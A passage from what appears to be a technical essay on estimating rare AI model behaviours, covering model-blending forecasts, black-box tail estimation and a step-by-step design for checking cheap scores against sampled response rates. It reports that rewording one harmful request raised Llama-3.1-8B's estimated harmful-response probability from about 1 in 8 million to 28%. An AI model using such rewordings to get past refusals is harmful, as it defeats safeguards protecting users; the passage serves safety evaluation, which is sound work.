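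The proposal's stated limits are that it needs a suitable related model and that the straight line is an observed pattern that may not hold elsewhere. The related model may also misbehave in different ways from the original. If it never shows the original model's usual failure, the blends will show little of that failure and the forecast will be too low. With a reasoning model, blending may also change how the model reasons as well as what it decides.

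These methods for complete responses all need the model's logits or weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) avoids this by searching over prompts. Eshra and colleagues find prompts that produce increasingly extreme behaviour, such as longer and longer responses, and multiply the probabilities of moving from each level to the next. They got estimates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they used artificial prompts built from another model's vocabulary and say the results don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. The method also needs a behaviour that comes in degrees, so it would be hard to apply to a single yes-or-no choice on a fixed prompt.

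### Testing a cheap score against sampled rates

An evaluator who has many prompts to score may still want something cheaper than sampling each one thousands of times. The comparison with sampled rates suggested earlier for no-thinking scores can test any answer-token score. One possible design is:

1. Choose 300 prompts of the kind the evaluation will use, and fix their wording, the reasoning effort and the sampling settings.
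2. Record the cheap score for every prompt before looking at any sampled responses.
3. Sample 200 complete responses to each prompt and classify them. At 5,000 tokens per trace, this takes about 300 million tokens.
4. Use half of the prompts to fit a curve that converts scores into rates, keeping different versions of one scenario in the same half.
5. Compare the converted scores with the sampled rates on the other half.

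The prompt's wording has to stay fixed because small changes can have very large effects. Angell and colleagues had a model rephrase harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful response was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest of 25 rewordings. A score for one version would be of little use for predicting a sampled rate for the other.

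The evaluator can check the ranking by computing the rank correlation between the scores and the sampled rates. Some disagreement will be sampling noise, which the evaluator can estimate by splitting each prompt's 200 responses into two halves and comparing their rates.

A high correlation can be uninformative if a trivial prediction would do as well. Despite their correlation of 0.91, Williams and colleagues did not find that their GPT-5.4 forecasts were better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. The forecasts were more useful for behaviours that had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, where they beat that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. A score that takes little compute should be compared with a similar baseline, such as an older model's rate on the same prompts.

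To check calibration, the evaluator can group the held-out prompts by converted score and compare each group's average score with its average sampled rate. The model should show the behaviour about 20% of the time on prompts with a converted score near 20%. The evaluator should also report the typical error on individual prompts, which group averages can hide.

Neither check says much about rare behaviour. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the score predicts 1 in 100,000, the squared error is less than 1 in 100 million, although the score is wrong by a factor of ten. Wu and Hilton use a measure that depends on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate q:

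p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 0 for a perfect estimate, 6.7 for one that is ten times too low, and 1.4 for one that is ten times too high. The heavier penalty for underestimates suits safety evaluations. The true p is unknown, but two scores on the same prompts differ only in p/q + ln q. The evaluator can replace p with the sampled rate in that expression, even if the sampled rate is 0.

Testing the tail also takes more responses than the other checks, and the evaluator has to pool them across prompts. Suppose the evaluator samples 500 responses to each of 200 held-out prompts with very low scores, and the average predicted rate is 1 in 10,000. About 10 events are then expected in the 100,000 responses, so 30 events would be strong evidence that the scores are too low. Zero events would suggest that the scores are too high and would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.003% on the average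 rate. For a single prompt, 500 responses without an event would only give an upper bound of about 0.6%.
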